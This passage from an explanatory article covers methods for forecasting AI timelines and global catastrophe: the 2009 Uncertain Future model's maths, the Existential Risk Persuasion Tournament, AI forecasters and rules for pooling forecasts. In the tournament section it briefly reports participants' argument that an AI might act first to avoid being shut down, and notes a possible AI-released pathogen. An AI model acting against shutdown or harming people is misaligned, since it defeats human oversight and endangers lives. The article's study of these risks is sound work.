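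The next step accounts for researchers becoming more productive. *A9 Math* measures progress in "research years", each equal to the work 100,000 ordinary researchers do in a year. If AI would have arrived in 2060, but smarter scientists have done ten extra research years of work by 2050, it arrives in 2050. Some of the gains come from iterated embryo selection, a hypothetical technique that would breed several generations of human embryos in the laboratory and select the most promising at each stage. The rest come from any technology that makes everybody's research more effective.

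Suppose that from 2035 onwards 5,000 embryo-selected future researchers are conceived each year, and that each will do the work of four ordinary ones. The model assumes that people contribute from the age of 20, so by 2060 six years' worth are active, or 30,000 people doing the work of 120,000. If other technologies also make everyone 20% more productive, the year 2060 contains:

1.2 × (100,000 + 120,000) / 100,000 = 2.64 research years

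The 20-year wait limits how much embryo selection can matter, because nobody conceived after 2050 can contribute before the model ends in 2070.

Finally, *A10 Math* combines AI with disasters in the same way as it combines the two kinds of AI. The table shows the whole calculation for one imaginary user, with a 40% chance of other AI and a 19% chance of disaster by 2070. The effect of the speed-up is simply assumed.

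| Output | Calculation | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AI | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 36% |
| Either kind of AI | 0.36 + 0.4 − 0.36 × 0.4 | 62% |
| AI after the speed-up | Assumed | 65% |
| AI or a disaster | 0.65 + 0.19 − 0.65 × 0.19 | 72% |

The 72% is the chance that business as usual ends by 2070, for better or worse. Most of it comes from the arrival of AI, which may turn out well, so the figure is not the probability of a catastrophe.

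### Averaging over an uncertain rate of disaster

The tool defined a disaster as any event that would set AI research back by decades or centuries, including events that need not kill anyone directly, such as a world government that restricts technology. Users entered a typical annual rate and a spread for 2010 and for 2070, separately for nuclear war and for all other disasters.

*A8 Math* introduces a quantity called the world's "disaster-proneness", written here as z. It follows a standard normal distribution, so a world with z = 0 is as dangerous as the user's median guess, and about one world in six has a z above 1. The logarithm of the disaster rate λ in year t is:

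ln λₜ = μₜ + σₜ z

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of λₜ. The tool calculates them by linear interpolation between the user's entries for 2010 and 2070. Since z is normal, λₜ is lognormal. The value of z stays the same over time, so a world that is unexpectedly dangerous in 2010 is still unexpectedly dangerous in 2070. A user who expects the danger to fade can lower μₜ over time.

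If z were known, the chance of at least one disaster in T years would follow from the usual formula, with the rates of all the years added together. Since z is unknown, the tool averages the result over all its possible values:

P = ∫ φ(z) [1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λ_T))] dz

Here φ(z) is the standard normal density, which gives each value of z its weight.

This example assumes a median rate of 0.1% a year, constant for 60 years, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of ten (σ = ln 10 ≈ 2.30). Four values of z show how quickly the chance of disaster rises as z increases.

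| Disaster-proneness z | Annual rate | Chance within 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 2 | 10% | 99.8% |

Ignoring the uncertainty and using the median rate gives a 5.8% chance of disaster, while averaging over all values of z gives 19.4%. The average is so much higher because a rate ten times higher than the median raises the chance by 39 percentage points, while a rate ten times lower reduces it by only 5. The most dangerous 16% of worlds account for about 63% of the averaged figure.

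Putting the mean rate into the formula overstates the probability of a disaster. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times exp(σ²/2), which here is 14.2 times the median, or 1.42% a year. Over 60 years that gives 57%, about three times the correct answer. The mean is so high because of a few extremely dangerous worlds. Those with z above 2 make up only 2.3% of the total but contribute 62% of the mean rate. A disaster within 60 years is almost certain in all of them, whether the rate is 10% a year or 1,000%, so together they can add no more than 2.3 percentage points to the probability. Using the mean rate in effect applies their excess danger to the safer worlds.

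The result also depends on z staying fixed. If each year's rate were a fresh draw from the same distribution, every world would eventually go through some very dangerous years, and the chance of disaster over 60 years would be 48%. With a fixed z, most worlds stay fairly safe throughout, so surviving for a while is evidence of living in one of these safer worlds. In the worked case, the chance of disaster is 6.5% in the first ten years but 2.2% in the last ten if none has occurred before then, even though the rate never changes in any individual world.

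Uncertainty about the annual rate can also lower the estimated probability of disaster. If the median rate were 2% a year, with the same spread, using the median alone would give 70% over 60 years, while averaging over the possible rates would give 61%. Disaster is already likely at the median rate, so lower rates can reduce the probability by more than higher rates can raise it.

The choice of method also matters less when the spread of possible annual rates is narrower. The tool's version of Martin Hellman's estimate for nuclear war had a median of 1% a year and a 90% range from 0.2% to 5%. Over 60 years, the median rate gives a probability of 45%, the mean rate gives 62%, and averaging the probability over the full distribution of rates gives 48%. Forecasters who know the rate to within a factor of two or three can mostly skip the averaging, but few people can claim to know the rate of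 an unprecedented disaster that well.

Rates are easy to get wrong even without this complication. The tool listed the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate as a 50% chance of human extinction this century and converted it to a median rate of 0.5% a year, apparently by dividing 50% by 100. But a constant rate of 0.5% a year gives only a 39% chance over a century. A 50% chance requires a rate of 0.69% a year.

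In about 71% of worlds, someone who learned the true rate would lower their forecast from the average of 19.4%, often to 1% or less. The Uncertain Future defends estimates that will probably be revised down. Someone who says 5% expects further information to bring the figure close to zero about 19 times in 20. Having to raise a forecast from one in a million to 5% would require much more explanation, because that should almost never happen.

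### The faults its designers listed

The Uncertain Future assumes that users' uncertainty about each input is independent of their uncertainty about the others, which it names as a major simplification. A single discovery could change several inputs at once. If a simulated brain has to copy individual neurons, for example, the simulation would need both more hardware and more neuroscience than if a coarse copy were enough.

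Put some invented numbers on this example. A user thinks that a coarse copy and a detailed copy are equally likely to be necessary. If a coarse copy will do, hardware and neuroscience each have an 80% chance of being ready by 2050, and if not, each has a 20% chance. Either way the user would enter 50% for each, and the tool would multiply them to get 25%. The correct chance that both are ready is:

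0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%

Correlation has the opposite effect when one success out of several is enough. Suppose that brain-like AI and other AI each have a 70% chance by 2050 if technology generally advances quickly and a 10% chance if it advances slowly, and that the two cases are equally likely. The user would enter 40% for each, and the tool would give a 64% chance of at least one, but the correct figure is 55%. Assuming independence therefore understates the chance of brain-like AI and then overstates the chance of at least one kind of AI. These errors may partly cancel out for a particular year, but not over the whole range of dates. If every technology depends on the same underlying rate of progress, very early AI and long stagnation are both more likely than the tool indicates.

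The disaster figures have the same weakness. The model uses separate values of z for nuclear war and for other disasters. In the worked case each has a 19.4% chance, so the chance of at least one is 35%. If both shared one value of z, perhaps because hostility between great powers makes every kind of disaster more likely, the chance of at least one would be 27%.

Forecasters can fix much of this without a complicated model. They can first ask about the shared cause, such as the general pace of technology, then ask the other questions separately for each answer and average the results. This takes more questions, and the designers were trying to limit how long their questionnaire about the next sixty years took to fill in.

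The designers also admitted that in their model, enhanced intelligence speeds up AI research but not the development of dangerous technologies or further work on enhancement. A world with many more brilliant biologists might also have more people able to design a pandemic. Users could set only the centre and width of each distribution, so they could not enter a belief that AI would come either very soon or very late, with little chance in between.

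The documentation is also inconsistent. The Uncertain Future's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* suggests that the AI graph after the speed-up also allows for catastrophes that halt research, but *A9 Math* describes only the speed-up. If the graph did allow for catastrophes, the last step would be wrong, because it would add disasters to a probability of AI that disasters had already reduced. The model also ends the run when a disaster occurs, so the final graph cannot show research recovering. A war that set research back by 30 years would still leave time for AI before 2070 if the war came early enough.

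### Can anyone score its forecasts?

The paper gives no date for human-level AI and no probability of a disaster. The tool produced a different forecast for each user, and no collection of those forecasts appears to have been published, so there is no overall track record to examine. Even a user who had kept the graphs would have trouble scoring them, because the definition of human-level AI includes the ability to take initiative, be creative and make plans, but gives no test or threshold. Two reasonable judges could disagree about whether the best AI systems of 2026 meet this definition.

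Some of the ready-made inputs had clearer outcomes. In September 2008 the geneticist George Church predicted that sequencing a human genome would cost $1,000 within a year. The designers turned this into a median of 2010 with a standard deviation of about one year, which leaves roughly a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching that price in 2014 or later. The sequencing company Illumina announced the first machine it said could reach that price in January 2014, and some cost estimates put the milestone later still. The designers chose that narrow spread themselves, although they advised users to widen their distributions because people are usually overconfident.

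Another preset is harder to judge. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had said he could model a complete human brain within about ten years. The designers' version of his view gave about a 73% chance that neuroscience would be ready for brain-like AI by 2026. Nobody has simulated a whole human brain, but events with a 73% chance fail to happen more than a quarter of the time. Neither case tests the model itself, since a correct model can still give a bad forecast if its inputs are bad.

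### Two successors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" kept the idea of using the human brain to estimate how much computing power AI needs. She used estimates of the brain's computing power by Carlsmith, then her colleague at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes* says that she was investigating when it would be feasible to train different kinds of AI systems.

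Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it for a moment. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra used a figure of that size as one anchor, on the theory that training an AI might take as much computation as a human childhood and early adulthood. Her highest anchor, around 10⁴¹ operations, was an estimate of all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She weighted these and several anchors between them, then forecast when somebody could afford that much computation. Her median date for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

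The largest change from the 2009 model was that Cotra dropped the separate step for neuroscience. She assumed that training could find a working system without anyone understanding how the brain works. She also let the budget grow over time, whereas it was fixed in the 2009 model, and she added improvements in algorithms, which reduce the computation a task requires. Her weighted anchors account for some of the correlation that the earlier tool left out, because each anchor is a hypothesis about the whole problem instead of a separate guess about one part. However, the answer depends on the weights, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them.

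The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published its current model in December 2025 and has since updated its forecasts. The model relies much more on measurements of existing AI systems than on the brain. It starts from the trend in METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The forecasters extend this trend to estimate when AI could take over the coding at a leading AI company, then simulate how that would speed up further research. As with the 2009 tool, readers can enter their own values on a website and see how the dates change.

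The speed-up resembles the research years in the 2009 model, but the additional researchers are now AI systems, which don't need 20 years before they can start work. They also create a feedback loop that the earlier model left out, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Suppose that each research year makes research 50% faster. The first research year takes 12 months, the next takes 8 and the one after that 5.3. The total never exceeds 36 months, no matter how many research years are added. With a 10% gain each time, the limit is 11 years. Diminishing returns and shortages of computing power would slow real research. The forecast depends heavily on how much they slow it, which is much harder to measure than a time horizon.

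Like the 2009 model, both successors forecast when AI will reach some level of ability. Neither calculates the chance that AI then causes a catastrophe, and neither has an equivalent of the 2009 model's disaster module. Leaving out such a module matters less when the forecast covers a short period. With the rates in the worked case, a disaster would interrupt research in 6.5% of worlds within ten years and in 19.4% within sixty.

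## Choosing forecasters and asking them

When data is missing for part of a model, someone has to estimate the numbers. Carlsmith used his own judgement, the 2009 tool relied on its users, and SaferAI asked nine experts and a language model. The choice of who makes the estimates can affect the result more than the model's structure does.

Domain experts know how reactors, viruses or AI systems work, but most have never had a forecast scored. Superforecasters have scored records, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two, but may have to learn the basics of a subject like virology quickly. AI systems can read more than either group and answer thousands of questions in a day, so their accuracy is easy to measure. But again, it can be measured only on questions that resolve soon, and nobody has a track record of forecasting global catastrophes.

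### What the Good Judgment Project found

Much of the case for superforecasters comes from a forecasting tournament on world affairs run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat four other university-based groups. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that training, teamwork and selection all improved accuracy.

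The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from a reference class, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. Chang and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained volunteers, a modest gain for very little time. Teams did better than individuals because their members could share information and question each other's reasoning.

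Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. Some of them had only been lucky. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between a forecaster's results in one year and the next at about 0.65, so someone two standard deviations above average would be expected to score about 1.3 above it the next year. The superforecasters' scores as a group did not fall toward the average in this way. But they were now working in elite teams, so their later scores reflect both their own skill and their teammates' help.

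The project does not show that generalists beat experts. According to one popular claim, superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, traced the claim to a comparison between the project's best algorithm for combining forecasts and a prediction market in which the analysts traded. They think the algorithm may explain much of the difference in accuracy.

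Most of the project's questions resolved within a year. Over that range, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary forecasters were at 100 days. Tetlock's earlier research on political experts found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 has a horizon more than 15 times as long.

### Private estimates, then discussion

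The oldest structured method for questioning a panel is Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. A newer version, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), adds a live discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018) describes the method.

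Panellists begin with a private estimate so that they can't copy the first person to speak. If ten people make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is about 32% of one person's. If they instead speak in turn, and each of the other nine moves halfway towards the first speaker's estimate, that estimate makes up 55% of the average. The typical error then rises to 57% of one person's, about the same as for the average of three independent estimates.

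When the answer is a quantity, such as the number of deaths, the facilitator asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give too narrow a range.

The facilitator then shows everyone the estimates without names and asks for the reasons behind them, particularly the highest and lowest. This often reveals that two people read the question differently. It also brings out evidence that only one person has, which groups tend to neglect because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

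Finally, the panellists revise their estimates in private. Nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public or agree to a compromise to end the meeting, and the results show any remaining disagreement. But the procedure can't produce evidence that no panellist has, and panellists who have all read the same few papers may all be confident in the same wrong answer.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

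The Forecasting Research Institute applied this approach to catastrophe on an unusually large scale in its 2022 tournament. From June to October, 169 people answered 59 questions, giving forecasts for several dates on many of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's publications give conflicting counts of the superforecasters and experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts and the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Bridget Williams's summary of the biological forecasts gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and the full report also counts 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. The experts included 32 AI specialists, smaller groups of specialists in nuclear, biological and climate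 risks, and 15 people who study long-run risks in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and each team wrote a shared page of the best arguments for high and low estimates. Next, the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams. In the last stage, each merged team could read another's work and respond to it. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

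The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts, and also gave prizes for good written arguments.

The tournament's overall median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. The tournament also produced forecasts for each cause, for which the experts are those who work on that cause.

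| Cause | Extinction by 2100, experts | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% | 1.8% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 9% |

Experts and superforecasters differed most about AI in percentage points. AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. In relative terms, the two groups differed most about extinction from pathogens, where the experts' estimate was 84 times as high. That ratio is uncertain because only seven biological experts completed the final survey.

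The relative gap between AI experts and superforecasters on AI risk was smaller for later deadlines. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. The ratio was about 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. As in the institute's later project on AI risk, part of the disagreement was about timing.

In Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments, people drew opposite conclusions from the same considerations. Sceptics said nobody would give AI control of critical systems because of the risk, while others expected people to do it for the efficiency. Sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill millions of people in remote places. Worried participants replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once, and that it could have a motive to act first if people might shut it down.

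Both groups could use historical data to forecast natural pandemics. Most teams estimated that pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years have occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of another by 2100. Both groups then lowered the figure because medicine has improved. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports final estimates of 8% from the experts and 4% from the superforecasters. He notes that the groups mostly agreed where past data were clear and disagreed about things that had never happened.

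The forecasts for engineered pathogens are harder to explain. Experts gave a much higher overall risk, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as a laboratory leak or an attack with a biological weapon. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have reconciled their overall estimates with their estimates for the separate routes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Nobody had to explain the difference, because the organisers kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the discussions in case participants gave each other dangerous ideas.

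Much of the disagreement about extinction from nuclear weapons concerned nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* also reports that participants were unsure how to derive a base rate from so few events.

Participants also estimated when humanity would die out. In her summary of the general questions, Williams gives median years of 6261 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. If the annual risk stayed constant at the level implied by the experts' 6% chance of extinction by 2100, the median would be around the year 2900. The superforecasters' 1% would put it around 7400. Both groups gave later medians, which suggests that they expect this century to be more dangerous than those that follow, if humanity survives it.

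Despite the gap between their forecasts, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. A forecaster who puts a risk below 1% can still think the world spends too little on it.

### Why so few minds changed

The two groups' forecasts were still far apart after four months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. The institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

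The experts may have been unusually worried from the start. The institute had recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement gives such risks high priority. Williams accepts that the biological experts were probably more concerned than people at an ordinary health-security conference would be. The experts who stayed to the end may have been even more unusual. A reader of the announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The rates were similar in the biological survey, where 7 of 14 experts completed the final round, compared with 73 of 89 superforecasters.

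Selection explains why the groups started so far apart better than it explains why they stayed there. It may have made the experts stubborn, since many had built careers around these dangers, but the superforecasters had no such stake in the answer and barely moved either. They had their own reasons for distrust. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that many colleagues saw recent progress as the latest hype in a field with a long history of it. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants and the full report mentions well-published AI researchers.

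Different starting points can keep people apart even when everyone reasons well. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that measures its strength:

new odds = old odds × strength of evidence

If the median AI expert and the median superforecaster both read an argument that they agree should multiply the odds of extinction by four, the expert goes from 3% to 11% and the superforecaster from 0.38% to 1.5%. The expert's odds are still eight times as high. They would move closer only if they interpreted some evidence differently, or if either treated the other's opinion as evidence.

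A survey after the tournament gives some support to this explanation. The organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so most of the gap would have remained even if the two groups had agreed completely about the arrival of powerful AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that participants disagreed about how fragile the world is as well as about AI.

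Participants also blamed fatigue. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another pointed out that experts and superforecasters met only after months of work, when the organisers no longer required anyone to post in the forum. McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the arguments too thinly and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements about AI.

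The Forecasting Research Institute's later project with worried and sceptical forecasters comes close to testing the fatigue explanation. Its 22 participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours each on AI risk alone. They hardly converged, although Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments well by the end. The institute estimates that one of the best short-run questions the project found would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups when it resolves in 2030. More time and a narrower focus would probably have improved the 2022 debate, but seem very unlikely to have settled it.

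The organisers suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome would embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. This pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger was several decades away, so it can't show which side was wrong.

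Outside reviewers had doubts about the statistics. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) in July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) in August. It later used an AI system to compare the original report with the journal version, and concluded that several major suggestions had not been followed, including a request for more statistical inference. The request matters most for the smallest groups. With seven biological experts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median has to run from the lowest answer to the highest. With 29 AI experts, it runs from the ninth-lowest to the ninth-highest. Both intervals assume that the experts were a random sample of their field, which they were not.

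Readers also can't settle the matter by trusting whoever has the better record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved so far, and that accuracy had no clear relationship with views on long-run risk. Other skilled forecasters, the users of the forecasting site Metaculus, put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30% in summer 2022, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. Alexander suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about such risks, which would be the same selection problem.

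### Newer panels on nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI

Skilled forecasters can also disagree enormously about events only a month away. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight people with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London within a month. Their answers ranged from 0.02% (1 in 5,000) to 0.000000005% (1 in 20 billion), according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Forecasting ordinary questions, even successfully, evidently gives people little practice in telling one tiny probability from another, so it would be a mistake to rely on any single forecaster for such a figure.

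In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The 2024 group gave a lower probability to an event with a death threshold about 80 times lower, and a forecast period five years shorter can't explain that. The groups were not identical and the world had changed in between, so individual forecasters were not necessarily inconsistent. But the comparison shows that one panel's median may not hold for a different panel or a different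 wording of the question.

The nuclear panel also compared six policies for reducing the risk. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, the highest scores went to secure crisis communication networks and "fail-safe reviews", in which a nuclear state checks its own systems for anything that could cause an accidental launch. Comparisons like this may be more useful to a government than the overall probability, since forecasters who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 5% can still agree on what would reduce it most.

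The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect an AI system to do this before 2030. Tests suggested that a model released in 2025 already had, which by the experts' own estimates would put the yearly chance at 1.5%.

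The institute also runs a standing panel on AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test in 2060, fifteen years later than experts did. By 2026, the two groups gave similar dates for a related milestone. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave this an 80% chance of happening by 2100. If it does happen by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. However, the follow-up survey to the tournament suggests that people who agree on the date can still give estimates of the danger that differ several-fold.

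### AI systems as forecasters

Language models became serious forecasters within a few years. ForecastBench, which Karger and others launched in 2024, gives people and AI systems the same questions before anyone knows the answers. In October 2025, its superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). The researchers extrapolated the trend and expected the models to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. AI systems have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of human competitors. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, and an AI won the cup in 2026.

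Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, ran a larger test in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). They used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025, on subjects from court cases to hurricanes, and to determine the answers in January. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so someone who knew that and forecast 29% every time would have scored 0.207, and Gemini 3 Pro's score was about a third lower. Breaking questions into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132 on one set.

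Bosse and colleagues did not compare the models with people on these questions. They also scored Gemini 3 Pro mostly on its own rulings, which could have favoured it, although a human forecaster who checked 100 rulings found only four errors.

All these results concern events that resolve soon and happen fairly often. Bosse and colleagues had planned to remove questions with probabilities below 2% or above 98%, which they considered trivial, but found so few that they kept them. Forecasts of extinction mostly fall below 2%. A benchmark with few such questions can show whether a system can distinguish 30% from 60%, but gives little evidence of whether it can distinguish 1% from 0.1%. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one event happen requires about 300 independent events if each has a 1% probability, or 3,000 if each has a 0.1% probability.

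Short-term questions also reward different skills from long-term ones. An AI system can do well on a three-month question by finding the latest news quickly and assuming that most things will stay as they are. Neither helps much with a technology that does not exist yet, and a system that habitually predicts no change could miss a real danger until it is too late. The simulated experts in SaferAI's cybercrime models had a related weakness, in that they gave ranges too narrow to include the extreme outcomes that matter most in a forecast of catastrophe.

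An AI system may also have been trained on the forecasts it is supposed to check. If its training data includes the 2022 tournament, it could repeat the tournament's figures of 3% or 0.38%, and counting that answer as a separate forecast would count the tournament's forecasters twice. Researchers could partly avoid this by asking for the separate steps of an argument, or by putting many related questions to the same system and looking for contradictions. An AI system can easily answer the same question in fifty forms, which would soon tire a person.

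## Combining many forecasts into one

Suppose five panelists have read the same evidence and discussed it, but still disagree about the chance of a certain catastrophe by 2100. Their estimates are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. A government that wants one figure has to pool these estimates by some rule. (A prediction market also pools opinions, through its price.) Three common rules give 7.3%, 1% and 1.6%.

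The five probabilities sum to 36.6%, so their arithmetic mean is 7.3%. The median is the middle answer, 1%. The third rule averages the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The five log-odds are −6.91, −5.29, −4.60, −2.94 and −0.85, and their average is −4.12. Converting back gives odds of 0.0163, or a probability of 1.6%. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives the same result, so this rule is also called the geometric mean of odds.

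| Rule | All five answers | If the lowest were one in a million | Without the 30% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3% | 7.3% | 1.65% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Average log-odds | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, which here supplies 82% of the total. Among the eight forecasts of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London, for instance, the highest was 1 in 5,000, which would have kept the mean at 1 in 40,000 or more whatever the other seven were. Average log-odds are much more sensitive to very low answers, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero regardless of the others. The median is barely affected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. This limits the influence of cranks, but also that of a lone panellist who knows something important.

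### Rival models and separate evidence

The right rule for combining forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each of a dozen rules gives exactly the right probability.

The mean is right when the forecasters hold rival models and one of the models is correct, but nobody knows which. If model i has a probability wᵢ of being correct and implies a probability pᵢ of catastrophe, the overall probability is:

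P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + wₙpₙ

With equal weights this is the ordinary mean. The 2009 model used the same rule when it averaged over worlds that were more or less prone to disaster.

Under rival models, the mean is also the right figure for a decision about expected loss. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe and costs 3% of the loss. It is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 3%, which it is using the mean (7.3%) but not using the other two rules. The precaution is still worth buying for someone who gives the most worried forecaster's 30% model only a 10% chance of being correct and divides the rest equally among the other four, because the weighted mean is then 4.5%.

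The mean is wrong when forecasters start from the same probability and then find separate pieces of evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that mostly defends the mean, gives an example with two experts who both say 25%. If both started from 50%, each found evidence that divides the odds by three. Together, the evidence lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:9, which is a probability of 10%. If both started from 10%, each found evidence that triples the odds. Together, the evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, which is 50%. All three rules above would give 25% in both cases.

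Averaging log-odds adds up the forecasters' evidence on the log-odds scale, then divides the total by the number of forecasters. According to Tammet and colleagues, this is exactly right for two forecasters with separate evidence and a starting probability of 50% if each has doubled the log-odds that their evidence justifies. It is also right if all the forecasters are repeating the same evidence. When honest forecasters have separate evidence, the average is too close to the starting probability.

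The essay's main objection to averaging log-odds is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A reader replied that one can rescale the figures to total 100%, but this raises the forecast for the first event from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because someone also asked about the other two. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, which is useful when a tournament asks about several causes of extinction and about the total risk.

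Defenders of log-odds have their own consistency argument. Suppose all five panellists agree that new evidence doubles the odds of catastrophe. Averaging their log-odds gives 3.2% whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating. Averaging their probabilities gives 13.6% if they pool first and 11.8% if they update first. However, if the panellists hold rival models, the evidence should also change the models' weights, because it was more likely under a model that put the catastrophe at 30% than under one that put it at 0.1%. With the weights corrected, updating first also gives 13.6%. The argument therefore favours log-odds only where the evidence has no bearing on whose model is right.

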